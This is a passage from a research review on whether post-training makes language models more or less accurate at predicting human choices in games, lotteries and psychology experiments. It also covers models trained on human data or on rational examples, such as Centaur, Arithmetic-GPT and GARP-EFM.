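This supports the claim in the paper's title that alignment makes models "normative", but the word covers both socially approved behaviour and equilibrium play. Shapira and colleagues attribute the poor predictions in repeated games to training that favours cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, so a model can't move toward both equilibrium and cooperation. A preference for approved behaviour and knowledge of game theory therefore need separate tests.

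The numbers behind the one-shot result are also inconsistent. The appendix lists each model's correlation with people's choices in these games, and none is higher than 0.16. The filter requires a correlation of at least 0.3, so no pair should have counted, but the paper reports 71 valid pairs. The appendix may be wrong, since models that agree fairly well with equilibrium would normally agree with people too when equilibrium predicts people well. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the lotteries are better evidence that post-training can help.

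Even the lottery result depends on the model family. According to the appendix, the post-trained version predicted lottery choices better in all eight Llama pairs. Among the Qwen pairs that pass the correlation filter, the base version predicted better in 19 and worse in 7, and the two versions were equal to two decimal places in 3. For example, the correlation with people's choices was 0.81 for the base version of Qwen2-72B and 0.72 for its post-trained version.

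### Predicting individual responses in Psych-201

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Marcel Binz and colleagues tested models on a much wider range of behaviour. They used Psych-201, their collection of transcripts from experiments on memory, language, learning, moral judgment and risky choice, as well as economic games. They scored models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families by the likelihood each model assigned to people's actual responses. The test set contained a held-out tenth of the participants in each dataset, up to a maximum of 100.

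For each experiment, they then calculated Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the base model's average score and the post-trained model's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive *d* here means that post-training made the predictions worse. The averages were:

| Kind of post-training | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests | 0.11 |
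| Reasoning training, which rewards correct answers reached step by step | 0.14 |
| Vision training, which teaches a model to process images | 0.07 |

These effects are small by the convention in psychology, where a *d* of 0.2 counts as small. But the base model was more human-like in nearly every direct comparison, and post-training reduced human-likeness on average in every domain.

The largest losses were in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on psycholinguistic tasks because they are essentially models of human language, and that reasoning training overwrites the mental shortcuts people use. The vision result is harder to explain this way, because learning to process images does not obviously push a model towards correct or approved behaviour. Part of the loss may therefore come from any further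 training that takes a model away from predicting human text.

The gap also grew with each generation of Qwen models. The average effect of instruction tuning was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the wider gap does not necessarily mean that newer post-trained models predict people worse than older ones. These figures come from one company's models, whose training methods changed in many ways between versions.

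Post-trained models tend to give more extreme probabilities, which could lower their scores even if they still rated the same responses most likely. If overconfidence were the only problem, post-trained models would pick the person's actual response as often as base models do. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that post-trained models picked it less often. Post-training must therefore have changed which response the models rate most likely in some cases. The check doesn't show how much of the loss in likelihood comes from overconfidence and how much from these changes.

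Giving the models information about each participant didn't improve their predictions. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, covering the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where available. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, where positive numbers mean better predictions. It was negligible even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that a transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which may be more useful for predicting their next response than their age or nationality.

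Further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of human choices, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

### Why the studies disagree about simple choices

Post-trained models predicted people better in Shapira and colleagues' one-shot games and lotteries, but worse on average in every Psych-201 domain. Yet Psych-201 also contains choices between lotteries, and data from the experiment that supplied the one-shot games.

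The scoring method could explain some of this, because Shapira and colleagues used correlation and Binz and colleagues used likelihood. Suppose two models predict how many people will take the riskier of two lotteries in three different problems:

| Problem | People who took the risk | Base model's prediction | Post-trained model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 2% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 50% |
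| C | 70% | 60% | 98% |

The post-trained model has the higher correlation, 1 against 0.96 for the base model, because its predictions rise in exact proportion to people's choices. But its average log-likelihood is lower, at −1.02 compared with −0.65, because it gives one option almost all the probability on problems where many people disagreed. Both studies could therefore be right about the same lotteries.

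The models also had different information. In Psych-201, each transcript includes everything the participant did earlier in the session. If someone has taken the safe option in the last 20 problems, a model can predict that they will probably do so again. Shapira and colleagues' models received each lottery or one-shot game on its own. A one-shot game in the middle of a Psych-201 transcript therefore comes with a history, much like a later round of bargaining, and base models had their biggest lead in later rounds.

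The result also depends on which models are compared. In Shapira and colleagues' lotteries, the base version did better than the post-trained version in five of the six Qwen3 pairs, which agrees with the Psych-201 result for that family. The choice of models can't explain the Llama results, however, because the post-trained Llama models did better in all the lottery comparisons.

Binz and colleagues report averages for whole domains, which could also hide an exception for one-shot games. Scoring the same predictions by both methods, with and without each participant's earlier choices, could settle the question.

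### How rewards could shift the predictions

Shapira and colleagues explain their results with a formula from earlier research on reinforcement learning. Training with human ratings usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The best possible result of such training is

*π*\*(*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*)

where *π*₀(*x*) is the starting model's probability for answer *x*, *r*(*x*) is the reward for that answer and *β* is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1.

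Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that a person will accept an offer. The reward for "accept" is one point higher than the reward for "reject", and the penalty strength *β* is 0.5. The weight on "accept" becomes 0.6 × exp(1/0.5), or about 4.43, while the weight on "reject" stays at 0.4. After rescaling, the trained model gives about a 92% chance of acceptance. A stronger penalty reduces the shift, and when *β* is 2, the chance is 71%.

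If 60% of people actually accept, the base model was exactly right and training made it overconfident, but if 90% accept, the same training made the prediction much better. The formula can therefore explain both the losses and the gains, depending on whether people tend to do what raters approve of. Shapira and colleagues think the responses that lose probability include retaliation and other behaviour that people often show in repeated games but raters wouldn't endorse.

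The formula also fits the drop in accuracy in Psych-201. If the base model gives acceptance only a 40% chance, the same reward and penalty raise it to 83%. The model's most likely answer changes from "reject" to "accept", which wouldn't happen if training only increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

But Shapira and colleagues did not measure the rewards any of their models received. The formula describes reinforcement learning that has reached its optimum, and post-training usually also includes supervised fine-tuning. The explanation also depends on whether what a model learns from raters' judgments of its answers to users carries over to its predictions of a stranger's behaviour in a bargaining game.

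A simpler explanation would be that post-training damages what a model learned in pretraining. Shapira and colleagues reject this because post-trained models would then do worse on every task, but they did better on lotteries and one-shot games. The lottery results are evidence against general damage, but they don't rule out that post-training weakens a model's ability to use a long record of earlier behaviour, which a single lottery doesn't test.

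### Human biases that appear after post-training

Post-training can also make a model's own choices look more human. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested older models for three well-known biases:

- The certainty effect is the extra appeal of a sure thing.
- The decoy effect occurs when people switch to an option because someone has added a clearly worse version of it.
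- Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

To test for the certainty effect, models chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Both probabilities in the second choice are four times those in the first, so anyone who maximises expected utility should prefer the same prize both times. Many people switch to the $3,000 when it becomes certain. The bias score is the share of answers favouring the $3,000 in the second choice minus the share in the first, so 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum.

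The scores for belief bias in this table come from invalid arguments. They measure how much better a model recognises such an argument as invalid when its conclusion is also unbelievable, compared with an argument about made-up objects:

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, also trained on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.65 |
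| T5, base | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Apart from the decoy effect, all the scores rose after instruction tuning, although T5's increase on the certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy effect was less consistent. When the decoy was a worse version of the more expensive product, instruction tuning raised Mistral's score from 0.03 to 0.24 but lowered T5's from 0.02 to −0.18.

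A base model can score near zero without choosing rationally. In the decoy questions, the base version of GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. A model that doesn't respond to the options can't show the decoy effect or the certainty effect. When Itzhak and colleagues first showed the base version of Mistral the format with a few unrelated questions and answers, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low, so the lack of examples explains only part of the difference between base and instruction-tuned models.

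In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether the instruction data taught the models these biases or whether the biases were already present in some form. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on the data developed for the other model. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in each of the 12 resulting models.

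Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models trained on the same instruction data. The researchers compared the two groupings with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are close to one another and far from other groups. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. The base model therefore mattered more, but both scores are low, so neither grouping separated the patterns cleanly. The researchers found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

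The direction of the change also depends on the model, and instruction tuning doesn't always make a model more biased in the human direction. In OLMo's original post-training, the certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13, the opposite of the human bias, while one measure of belief bias rose from 0.00 to 0.53. If base models differ this much in how they respond to instruction tuning, a dataset of economically coherent choices could also affect them differently.

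These findings are compatible with post-trained models predicting people less well, because a model can have a human bias but exaggerate it. Suppose 80% of people take the certain $3,000. A base model that gives this choice a 50% chance shows no clear preference, while a post-trained model that gives it 99% shows a strong certainty effect. The base model still predicts people better, with an average log-likelihood of −0.69 compared with −0.93.

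Itzhak and colleagues asked models to make their own choices, while Shapira and colleagues tested models' predictions about other people. A model can be biased in its own choices and still expect people to be more rational than they are. *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Shapira and colleagues cite, found that models overestimate how often people behave as normative theory recommends. A model trained to give correct answers is likely to make this mistake if it treats the correct answer as a guide to what people will do.

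The age of the models may also matter. Binz and colleagues cite several experiments in which early models had human-like biases, while newer, more heavily post-trained models behaved more rationally. Bini and colleagues found the opposite trend on preference questions, where larger and newer models tended to give more human-like answers. One general rule therefore seems unlikely to cover all biases.

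### Would training for economic rationality have the same effect?

Ordinary post-training rewards answers that raters like or that a program can mark as correct. It doesn't directly reward consistency between choices, and the behaviour that raters approve of may be far from payoff maximisation. For example, before Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on selfish choices, it cooperated much more than people did. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Binz and colleagues measured the coherence of their models' choices, so their results don't show that the less human-like models were more coherent.

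Reasoning training is somewhat closer to economic training because it rewards correct answers. Its average effect of 0.14 suggests that training on economics problems with an answer key might also reduce human-likeness slightly. This effect is weaker evidence about training on consistency alone, because a model can be consistent and still have human-like goals.

The effect would probably also depend on which axiom the training enforces. The people in Chen and colleagues' experiment had average CCEIs above 0.96, so their budget choices nearly satisfied GARP, and a model could satisfy it fully without departing much from what they did. Many people violate Independence in Allais's choice problems, however, and a model trained never to violate it could not reproduce their pattern of choices.

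A brief search found no study that measured human-likeness before and after training a model explicitly for economic rationality. The closest is Lu and colleagues' experiment, which allows only a rough comparison of GPT-4o's own choices with people's.

Related work shows that such an experiment would be practical. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied how models choose between assets with different expected returns and risks. All 12 models tested were risk-averse, but to different degrees. The models ranked assets consistently, yet adding a third, clearly worse asset could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two, much as a decoy does. Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned an open model toward several target levels of risk aversion, using a utility function with a single risk-aversion parameter. They report that the model's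 choices closely matched the targets.

Researchers could compare a model's predictions on the lottery problems that Shapira and colleagues used before and after this training. They would need at least two versions of the model, one with no aversion to risk and one with a typical person's level. If both became worse at predicting people, the cause might be the consistency of the training data or just the extra training. A third version, fine-tuned on the same number of unrelated problems, would help distinguish these explanations.

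## What training makes a model better at predicting people?

The most direct method is to train a model on records of what people chose. This usually improves its predictions of decisions like those in the records, and sometimes of new kinds of decisions. Training on correct arithmetic, or on perfectly consistent purchases, has also made two specialised models better at predicting people.

### Centaur

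Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, the best-known model trained on human choices, in 2025, the year before they released Psych-201. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on an earlier collection called Psych-101. The collection contains transcripts from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The experiments include gambles, memory tests and games in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best.

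Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and what the participant did. Binz and colleagues scored the model only on the participant's responses, so it learned to predict people's choices and not the wording of the instructions. They left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained a small addition to them, a common method called low-rank adaptation. Where the original model multiplies its input by a table of weights *W*, the tuned model uses

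*W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If *B* is eight columns wide and *A* is eight rows high, they contain only 128,000 numbers between them. Training so few numbers is cheaper, and the model is less likely to fit accidents of the training data.

Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. Centaur's average log-likelihood on these participants' responses was −0.44, compared with −0.58 for the original Llama and −0.56 for psychological models designed for the particular experiments. Centaur's score is equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of 64%, and Llama's is equivalent to 56%.

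Centaur also predicted people better than the original Llama did on three tasks that differed from its training data. The first was a familiar learning task with a new story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships. The second offered three options where the original task had offered two. The third used logic problems, which Psych-101 did not include.

Some psychologists doubt that these scores show anything about human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), reported that Centaur could recall a list of 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. This shows that Centaur can predict people well in familiar experiments without having their limits. A possible defence is that no ordinary memory experiment uses such a long list, so nothing in the training data would have taught Centaur to fail.

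Wei Liu and Nai Ding raised a different objection in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). When they removed the task description or replaced the instructions with misleading ones, Centaur often still predicted what the original participants had done. Some of its accuracy must therefore come from patterns in a participant's earlier responses.

The later results on Psych-201 partly address this objection. On tasks that were new in that collection, Centaur predicted people better than its starting model did, by an average effect size of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Both models had the same earlier responses to work from, so those responses alone can't explain the gain, though Centaur may have learned to use them better. The true effect could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. The estimate of 0.28 is more than twice the average loss of 0.11 that Binz and colleagues found after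 instruction tuning.

### A game that Centaur had not learned

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested models on the 11–20 money request game. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Requesting 20 is safe, but 19 is better if the other player requests 20, and 18 is better if the other player requests 19. Economists call the number of steps down from 20 a player's level of reasoning. The typical request among the 108 participants in the original experiment was 17, or three steps.

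Equilibrium theory instead predicts that players request 15 or 16 half the time. A request of 20 always earns 20, so in the mixed equilibrium every request that players use must earn 20 on average. Requesting 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player requests 20, so that chance must be 5%. The same reasoning gives the chances of requesting 19 (10%), 18 (15%), 17 (20%) and 16 (25%). Players request 15 the remaining 25% of the time.

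Gao and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama, each play the game 1,000 times. Most tended to request 19 or 20, and every model's distribution of requests differed significantly from people's. Asking for step-by-step reasoning rarely helped, and neither did giving the models the age, income, religion and other details of 143 real people. When the prompt included three worked examples, the models mostly copied the numbers in them.

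Fine-tuning worked better. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the choices and reasons that people gave in the original experiment, and its requests became statistically indistinguishable from theirs. But the training and the test used the same game and the same human answers, so the model may have learned only how often to give each number. As Gao and colleagues point out, the result does not indicate how GPT-4o would behave in a new situation.

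A better test would be to give the tuned GPT-4o the two variants of the game that they had already tried on some of the untuned models. In one variant, a player who requests 20 also gets the bonus if the other player requests 11. This makes 20 more attractive, and people respond by requesting 19 more often. If the tuned GPT-4o had learned something about how people reason, its requests should change in the same way.

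Centaur was trained on much broader data and gave varied answers, but their distribution did not match that of people's requests either. One possible reason is that the game consists of a single decision, so Centaur had no earlier responses to use. Matching the spread of people's answers may also become harder as models improve. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites a line of research that found more capable models give less varied answers.

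### Risk preferences for invented people

A bank might want to predict how a particular customer feels about risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models give different people suitably different attitudes to risk, and proposes a measure of this called the Risk Disparity Score. In the first version of the paper, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) had a large model invent 400 personas, such as a software engineer in Dubai who follows the stock market, and then tested two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

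When the researchers asked Llama directly about each persona's attitude to risk, it classified 44% of the men as risk-loving but only 4% of the women. Research on people also finds that women are more cautious on average, but such a wide gap seems to reflect a stereotype more than an accurate prediction.

The difference almost disappeared when the models had to choose between gambles and certain sums on each persona's behalf. The researchers summarised these choices with the value function from prospect theory:

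*v*(*x*) = *x*^*α* for gains, and −*λ*(−*x*)^*β* for losses

A *λ* above 1 usually means that losses count for more than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at about 2.25 for people. Llama's average was 0.52 for the male personas and 0.49 for the female ones, so its choices gave losses too little weight for both.

To correct this, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a risk-loving persona, the preferred answer might say that risky bets are thrilling, and the rejected one that safe options are better. DPO minimises

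−log *σ*(*b* × [log(*π*(*y*₁)/*π*₀(*y*₁)) − log(*π*(*y*₂)/*π*₀(*y*₂))])

Here *y*₁ is the preferred answer, *y*₂ is the rejected one, *π* is the probability under the model in training and *π*₀ is the probability under the starting model. The function *σ* turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and *b* is a scaling factor. If training doubles the probability of *y*₁ and halves that of *y*₂, the expression in square brackets rises from 0 to about 1.39, and the loss falls.

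The researchers tested the trained models on four groups of new personas, each bold or cautious about gains and bold or cautious about losses. Llama's average *λ* rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for personas cautious about both and fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for those bold about both. The changes were in the right direction for all four groups, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed the same.

But the trained Llama still did not choose as a cautious person would. With its average parameters for the most cautious group, losing $100 counted about 37% as much as winning $100, up from 28% before training. For a typical person, the loss counts more than twice as much as the gain. The weight on gains hardly changed, and the published version's abstract claims an improvement only for the loss parameters.

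The training data also contained no human choices. A language model selected the attitude that suited each persona, and the test personas were invented too. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can make a model differentiate more between personas, but not that the model predicts real people any better.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) also uses DPO, with training data drawn mainly from financial lotteries. The version trained toward the most risk-seeking utility function scored highest on financial risk-taking, but the training seems to have had little effect on other kinds of risk-taking.

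### Lotteries described in words

In everyday life, people seldom know exact probabilities. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) used 1,000 choices in which a language model had replaced the numbers with descriptions. In one example, option A pays 1 for certain, while option B pays 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise. B always pays more, so nobody who saw the numbers should choose A. But the descriptions present A as consistent and B as suited to people who enjoy risk, so someone who read only the descriptions could reasonably choose A.

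An average of 31 people made each choice, and their bonus depended on the result. Marantz and Plonsky used 900 of the problems to build their models and the other 100 to test them. The models predicted the share of people who chose option A.

Some of the models used BEAST, a psychological theory in which people combine a sense of expected value with a partly biased mental sample of what might happen. BEAST has won two competitions for predicting choices between numerical lotteries. These are the mean squared errors on the test problems, where lower is better:

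| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on verbal and numerical choices | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on verbal choices | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on verbal choices and 20,000 numerical choices generated by BEAST | 0.0123 |
| Small neural network using numerical representations of the descriptions | 0.0138 |
| Untuned language model, with its answers adjusted to fit human choices | 0.0170 |
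| Untuned language model playing ten personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Features based on BEAST that a language model extracted from the descriptions | 0.0395 |

An error of 0.0110 means that predictions typically missed by about 10 percentage points. Much of that is unavoidable. If exactly half of all people would choose A, the share choosing A in a random group of 31 would have a variance of 0.25/31, or about 0.008, so even a perfect forecaster would have an error of that size. The fine-tuned GPT-4o therefore has limited room for improvement on these problems.

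Training on people's real choices between numerical lotteries seemed to help GPT-4o predict choices between verbal ones, while training on choices generated by the theory did not. But the differences among the three versions of GPT-4o are small for a test with 100 problems and might be due to chance.

Theory was more useful when people saw the problems in numerical form. On 104 such problems, GPT-4o had an error of 0.0104 after fine-tuning on similar choices, compared with about 0.009 for BEAST-GB, which combines theory with machine learning. The two methods were equally good at predicting which option most people would choose.

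### Learning to calculate expected values

Arithmetic-GPT had much less to learn from than these models. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained it from nothing on a million equations. It has about 10 million parameters, and its vocabulary consists mainly of numbers and arithmetic symbols. The equations were the kind one needs to calculate an expected value or the present value of money paid later. For example, if each year of waiting reduces the value of money by 20%, then $1 in a year and $10 in two years are together worth

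0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2

today. The model never saw a human choice during this training, and it learned the arithmetic well. On new equations, it gave the correct answer an average probability of up to 98%.

Zhu and colleagues also varied how often different numbers appeared. In the "ecological" version, probabilities were distributed like those expressed by English phrases for likelihood, which describe very high or very low chances more often than middling ones. Amounts were distributed like payments from British bank accounts, where small sums are much more common than large ones. In the uniform version, every probability and amount was equally likely.

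The trained model could complete equations but not choose between options. To predict people's choices, Zhu and colleagues gave it the calculation for each option and for the difference between them, and took its internal representation of each calculation, a list of 320 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to human choices, using these lists to predict the share of people who chose each option.

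The two largest datasets came from an experiment on risky choice with 15,153 participants and one on choices between earlier and later payments with 12,906. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained, on problems that the researchers had kept out of the fitting:

| Basis for the prediction | Risky choices | Earlier or later payments |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 33.1% | 50.4% |
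| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological equations without correct answers | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform equations | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological equations | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Representations from Llama 3 70B, given the problems in words | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| Neural network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

Training on correct arithmetic made the representations much more useful for predicting people. Using realistic numbers helped only a little more, and 10,000 equations worked as well as a million. But much of the predictive accuracy came from the regression. Even with an untrained network with random weights, it explained a third of the variation in risky choices and half in the other dataset.

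The paper's headline figures are higher because Zhu and colleagues fitted and scored the regression on the same choices. For risky choices, Arithmetic-GPT explained 70.8% of the variation this way. A regression with 960 inputs can partly fit chance patterns in the data, so the 57.7% on new problems is the better estimate. That is still more than prospect theory's 51.5%, even though Zhu and colleagues scored prospect theory on the choices they had fitted it to.

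They suggest that people's departures from expected value may come from errors in calculation. In support of this, they reduced the model's representations of probabilities to a single scale and found that it was distorted in the same way as human judgment. The curve they fitted is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*)

with *γ* at 0.58, compared with estimates of 0.61 to about 0.7 for people. At 0.58, a 1% chance counts as about 6% and an even chance as about 40%. The match for losses was less close. The representations implied that losses count 1.4 times as much as gains, well below the human estimate of 2.25, although Zhu and colleagues describe the overall match as quantitative.

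These curves don't establish that people miscalculate, because the model calculated almost perfectly despite the distorted scale inside its network. The uniform version also predicted people nearly as well, although Zhu and colleagues found fewer human-like distortions in it, so the accurate predictions can't depend much on those distortions.

### Forecasting purchases from consistent examples

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers such as sales or temperatures, on choices constructed to be consistent. They created 50,000 artificial shoppers, each with 50 purchases of three goods, and made each shopper's purchases together satisfy GARP. They used four fifths of the shoppers to train the model by low-rank adaptation and the rest to check its progress.

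The human data came from a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three assets. The model received a person's first 35 choices and the prices for the following rounds, then forecast what the person would buy. Aguiar and Kashaev measured the distance between the forecast and the actual purchase:

| Rounds forecast | Random purchases within the budget | Original Chronos-2 | After training on consistent purchases | Reduction from training |
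|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The reductions of 17% to 18% are a better guide to the improvement than the 31% reduction. The trained model's error was about 14 at every horizon, so the 31% figure reflects the original model's unusually large error on the first round. With only one forecast per person, that error may be an accident of the particular prices.

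Only 20 of the 154 people were consistent enough to satisfy GARP over all 50 rounds, and the group's average CCEI was 0.87. Training on perfectly consistent shoppers still improved the ten-round forecasts for 121 people and worsened them for 33. The trained model's forecasts tended to be better for more consistent people, with a correlation of 0.46 between CCEI and accuracy, but the average difference between those who satisfied GARP and those who didn't was small.

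It is uncertain whether consistency itself was responsible. The artificial shoppers also spent their whole budget every time, so Chronos-2 learned from the examples that people buy less of a good when its price rises and that spending more on one good leaves less for the others. It would learn the same things from shoppers who divided their budgets at random, even though they would often violate GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev compared their model with random purchases, but not with a copy of Chronos-2 trained on random purchases, which would show how much GARP adds.

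They prefer training on consistent examples to adding a penalty for inconsistency, as Andrews proposes, partly because someone has to decide how much weight to give the penalty. But a penalty applies to the model's own answers, whereas training on consistent examples doesn't guarantee consistent forecasts. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest checking whether the model's forecasts satisfy GARP, but they don't report the result of such a check.

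### Why rational examples can help

People's choices often have a large rational component. They usually prefer a gamble with a much higher expected value, and they usually buy less of something when its price rises. A model that already represents expected values or budgets has less to learn from human data, because it only needs to learn how people differ from rational choice theory.

Allais's gambles show how this can work. L1 is worth $9 more than L2 on average, and L3 is worth $9 more than L4. A model that predicts choices only from these differences has to make the same prediction for both pairs, so it can't reproduce the human pattern. But suppose a regression fitted to people's choices gives the log-odds of taking the riskier gamble as

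0.05 × difference in expected value − 0.9 if the other option is certain

These numbers are invented for illustration. For L3 against L4, the log-odds are 0.45, so the model predicts that 61% of people will take L3. For L1 against L2, the certain $2,400 reduces the log-odds to −0.45, so the model predicts that only 39% will take L1. The model now predicts that most people will choose L2 over L1 and L3 over L4, as Allais found. The first term comes from rational calculation and the second from human data.

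With Arithmetic-GPT, a regression fitted to people's choices captured how they departed from economic rationality. Aguiar and Kashaev never trained Chronos-2 on the participants' choices, so it had to infer each person's habits from the 35 purchases it received, including any inconsistent ones.

Rational examples are probably most useful when human data is scarce. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Bourgin and colleagues in which a model first learned from choices generated by a psychological theory. It then needed only a small amount of human data to predict people extremely well. In Zhu and colleagues' own comparison, where thousands of human choices were available, the ordinary neural network predicted risky choices slightly better than Arithmetic-GPT.

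The theory also has to be roughly right about the decision being predicted. In Van Leeuwen and Alger's games, people accepted most unequal offers, so payoff maximisation is a good starting point for predicting that choice. But they returned money in a third of trust games, so a model that started from payoff maximisation would need much more correction there.

Arithmetic-GPT can't process sentences, and Chronos-2 works with series of numbers. Neither started with the knowledge of human behaviour that a general-purpose chat model gets from ordinary text, so these experiments can't show whether training for rationality would damage that knowledge.

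Zhu and colleagues' results for Llama 3 70B are more relevant to chat models because the model they used was post-trained. When they asked it to choose between the risky options itself, its choice probabilities explained only 14% of the variation in people's choices. A regression on its internal representations of the same problems explained 54%. A model can therefore choose differently from people and still contain much of the information needed to predict them. If training for economic rationality changed a model's choices but not its internal representations, a developer might still be able to get good predictions of people's choices by fitting a small extra layer to human data.

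## Should a model be trained to choose rationally or as people do?

The answer depends on what the model is used for. An agent that buys or negotiates for someone should serve that person's goals, while a stand-in for experimental participants should reproduce their mistakes. A model that gives advice needs both abilities, because it has to recommend a good choice and foresee how other people will react to it.

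### Agents, stand-ins and advisers

Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *Homo economicus*, which they call *machina economicus*, and ask what rules should govern an economy of such agents. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, David Parkes explained that economics and AI share a language of utility, probability and reasoning about others. In his view, rational models may suit well-designed algorithms better than they suit people. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*, he gave the example of a purchase in which his software agent talks to the seller's. If only one of the two agents reasons well, the other agent's owner is likely to get a worse deal.

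Raman and colleagues apply this argument to language models. They hope for personalised economic agents and think users need a way to judge whether such an agent is reliable enough to trust. One of their measures is the model's score on its worst subject, which matters to someone whose agent chooses well between job offers but badly between medical treatments.

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) instead treat a language model as an implicit model of a human being, which they call *Homo silicus*. The model has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people discuss what to buy and how to bargain, and its developers have trained it to respond much as a person would. Economists can give it preferences and information, put it in a situation and observe what it does, as they do with *Homo economicus* on paper.

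In one experiment, Horton and colleagues adapted a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which a shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of respondents to the original survey called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political outlooks and four price rises, and ran each combination 100 times. The simulated socialists objected more than the simulated libertarians, and bigger rises drew more objections. But in about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were the same, so the model varied much less than a group of people probably would.

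Horton and colleagues recommend such simulations mainly for piloting experiments, and accept that only data from people can confirm the results. (All three have a financial interest in the company behind the software they use.) But even in a pilot, the simulated people need human biases. Suppose an economist wants to know whether enrolling workers in a savings plan by default would raise saving. If the simulated workers have no bias toward the status quo, the pilot will show little effect, and she may abandon a policy that would have worked. Horton and colleagues found that some models had a strong status quo bias and others had hardly any.

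*(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) points out that developers seldom want an agent to be as rational as possible. People may trust an agent more if it is more human-like, but it can also seem untrustworthy if it imitates human reasoning errors. An AI adviser can be friendly without sharing its client's mistakes about probability, so training could aim for a friendly manner without those mistakes.

### The money pump

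The classic argument for training agents to be coherent is that incoherent ones lose money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with an academic in 1955 who can have one of three contracts:

- A: full professor, $5,000
- B: associate professor, $5,500
- C: assistant professor, $6,000

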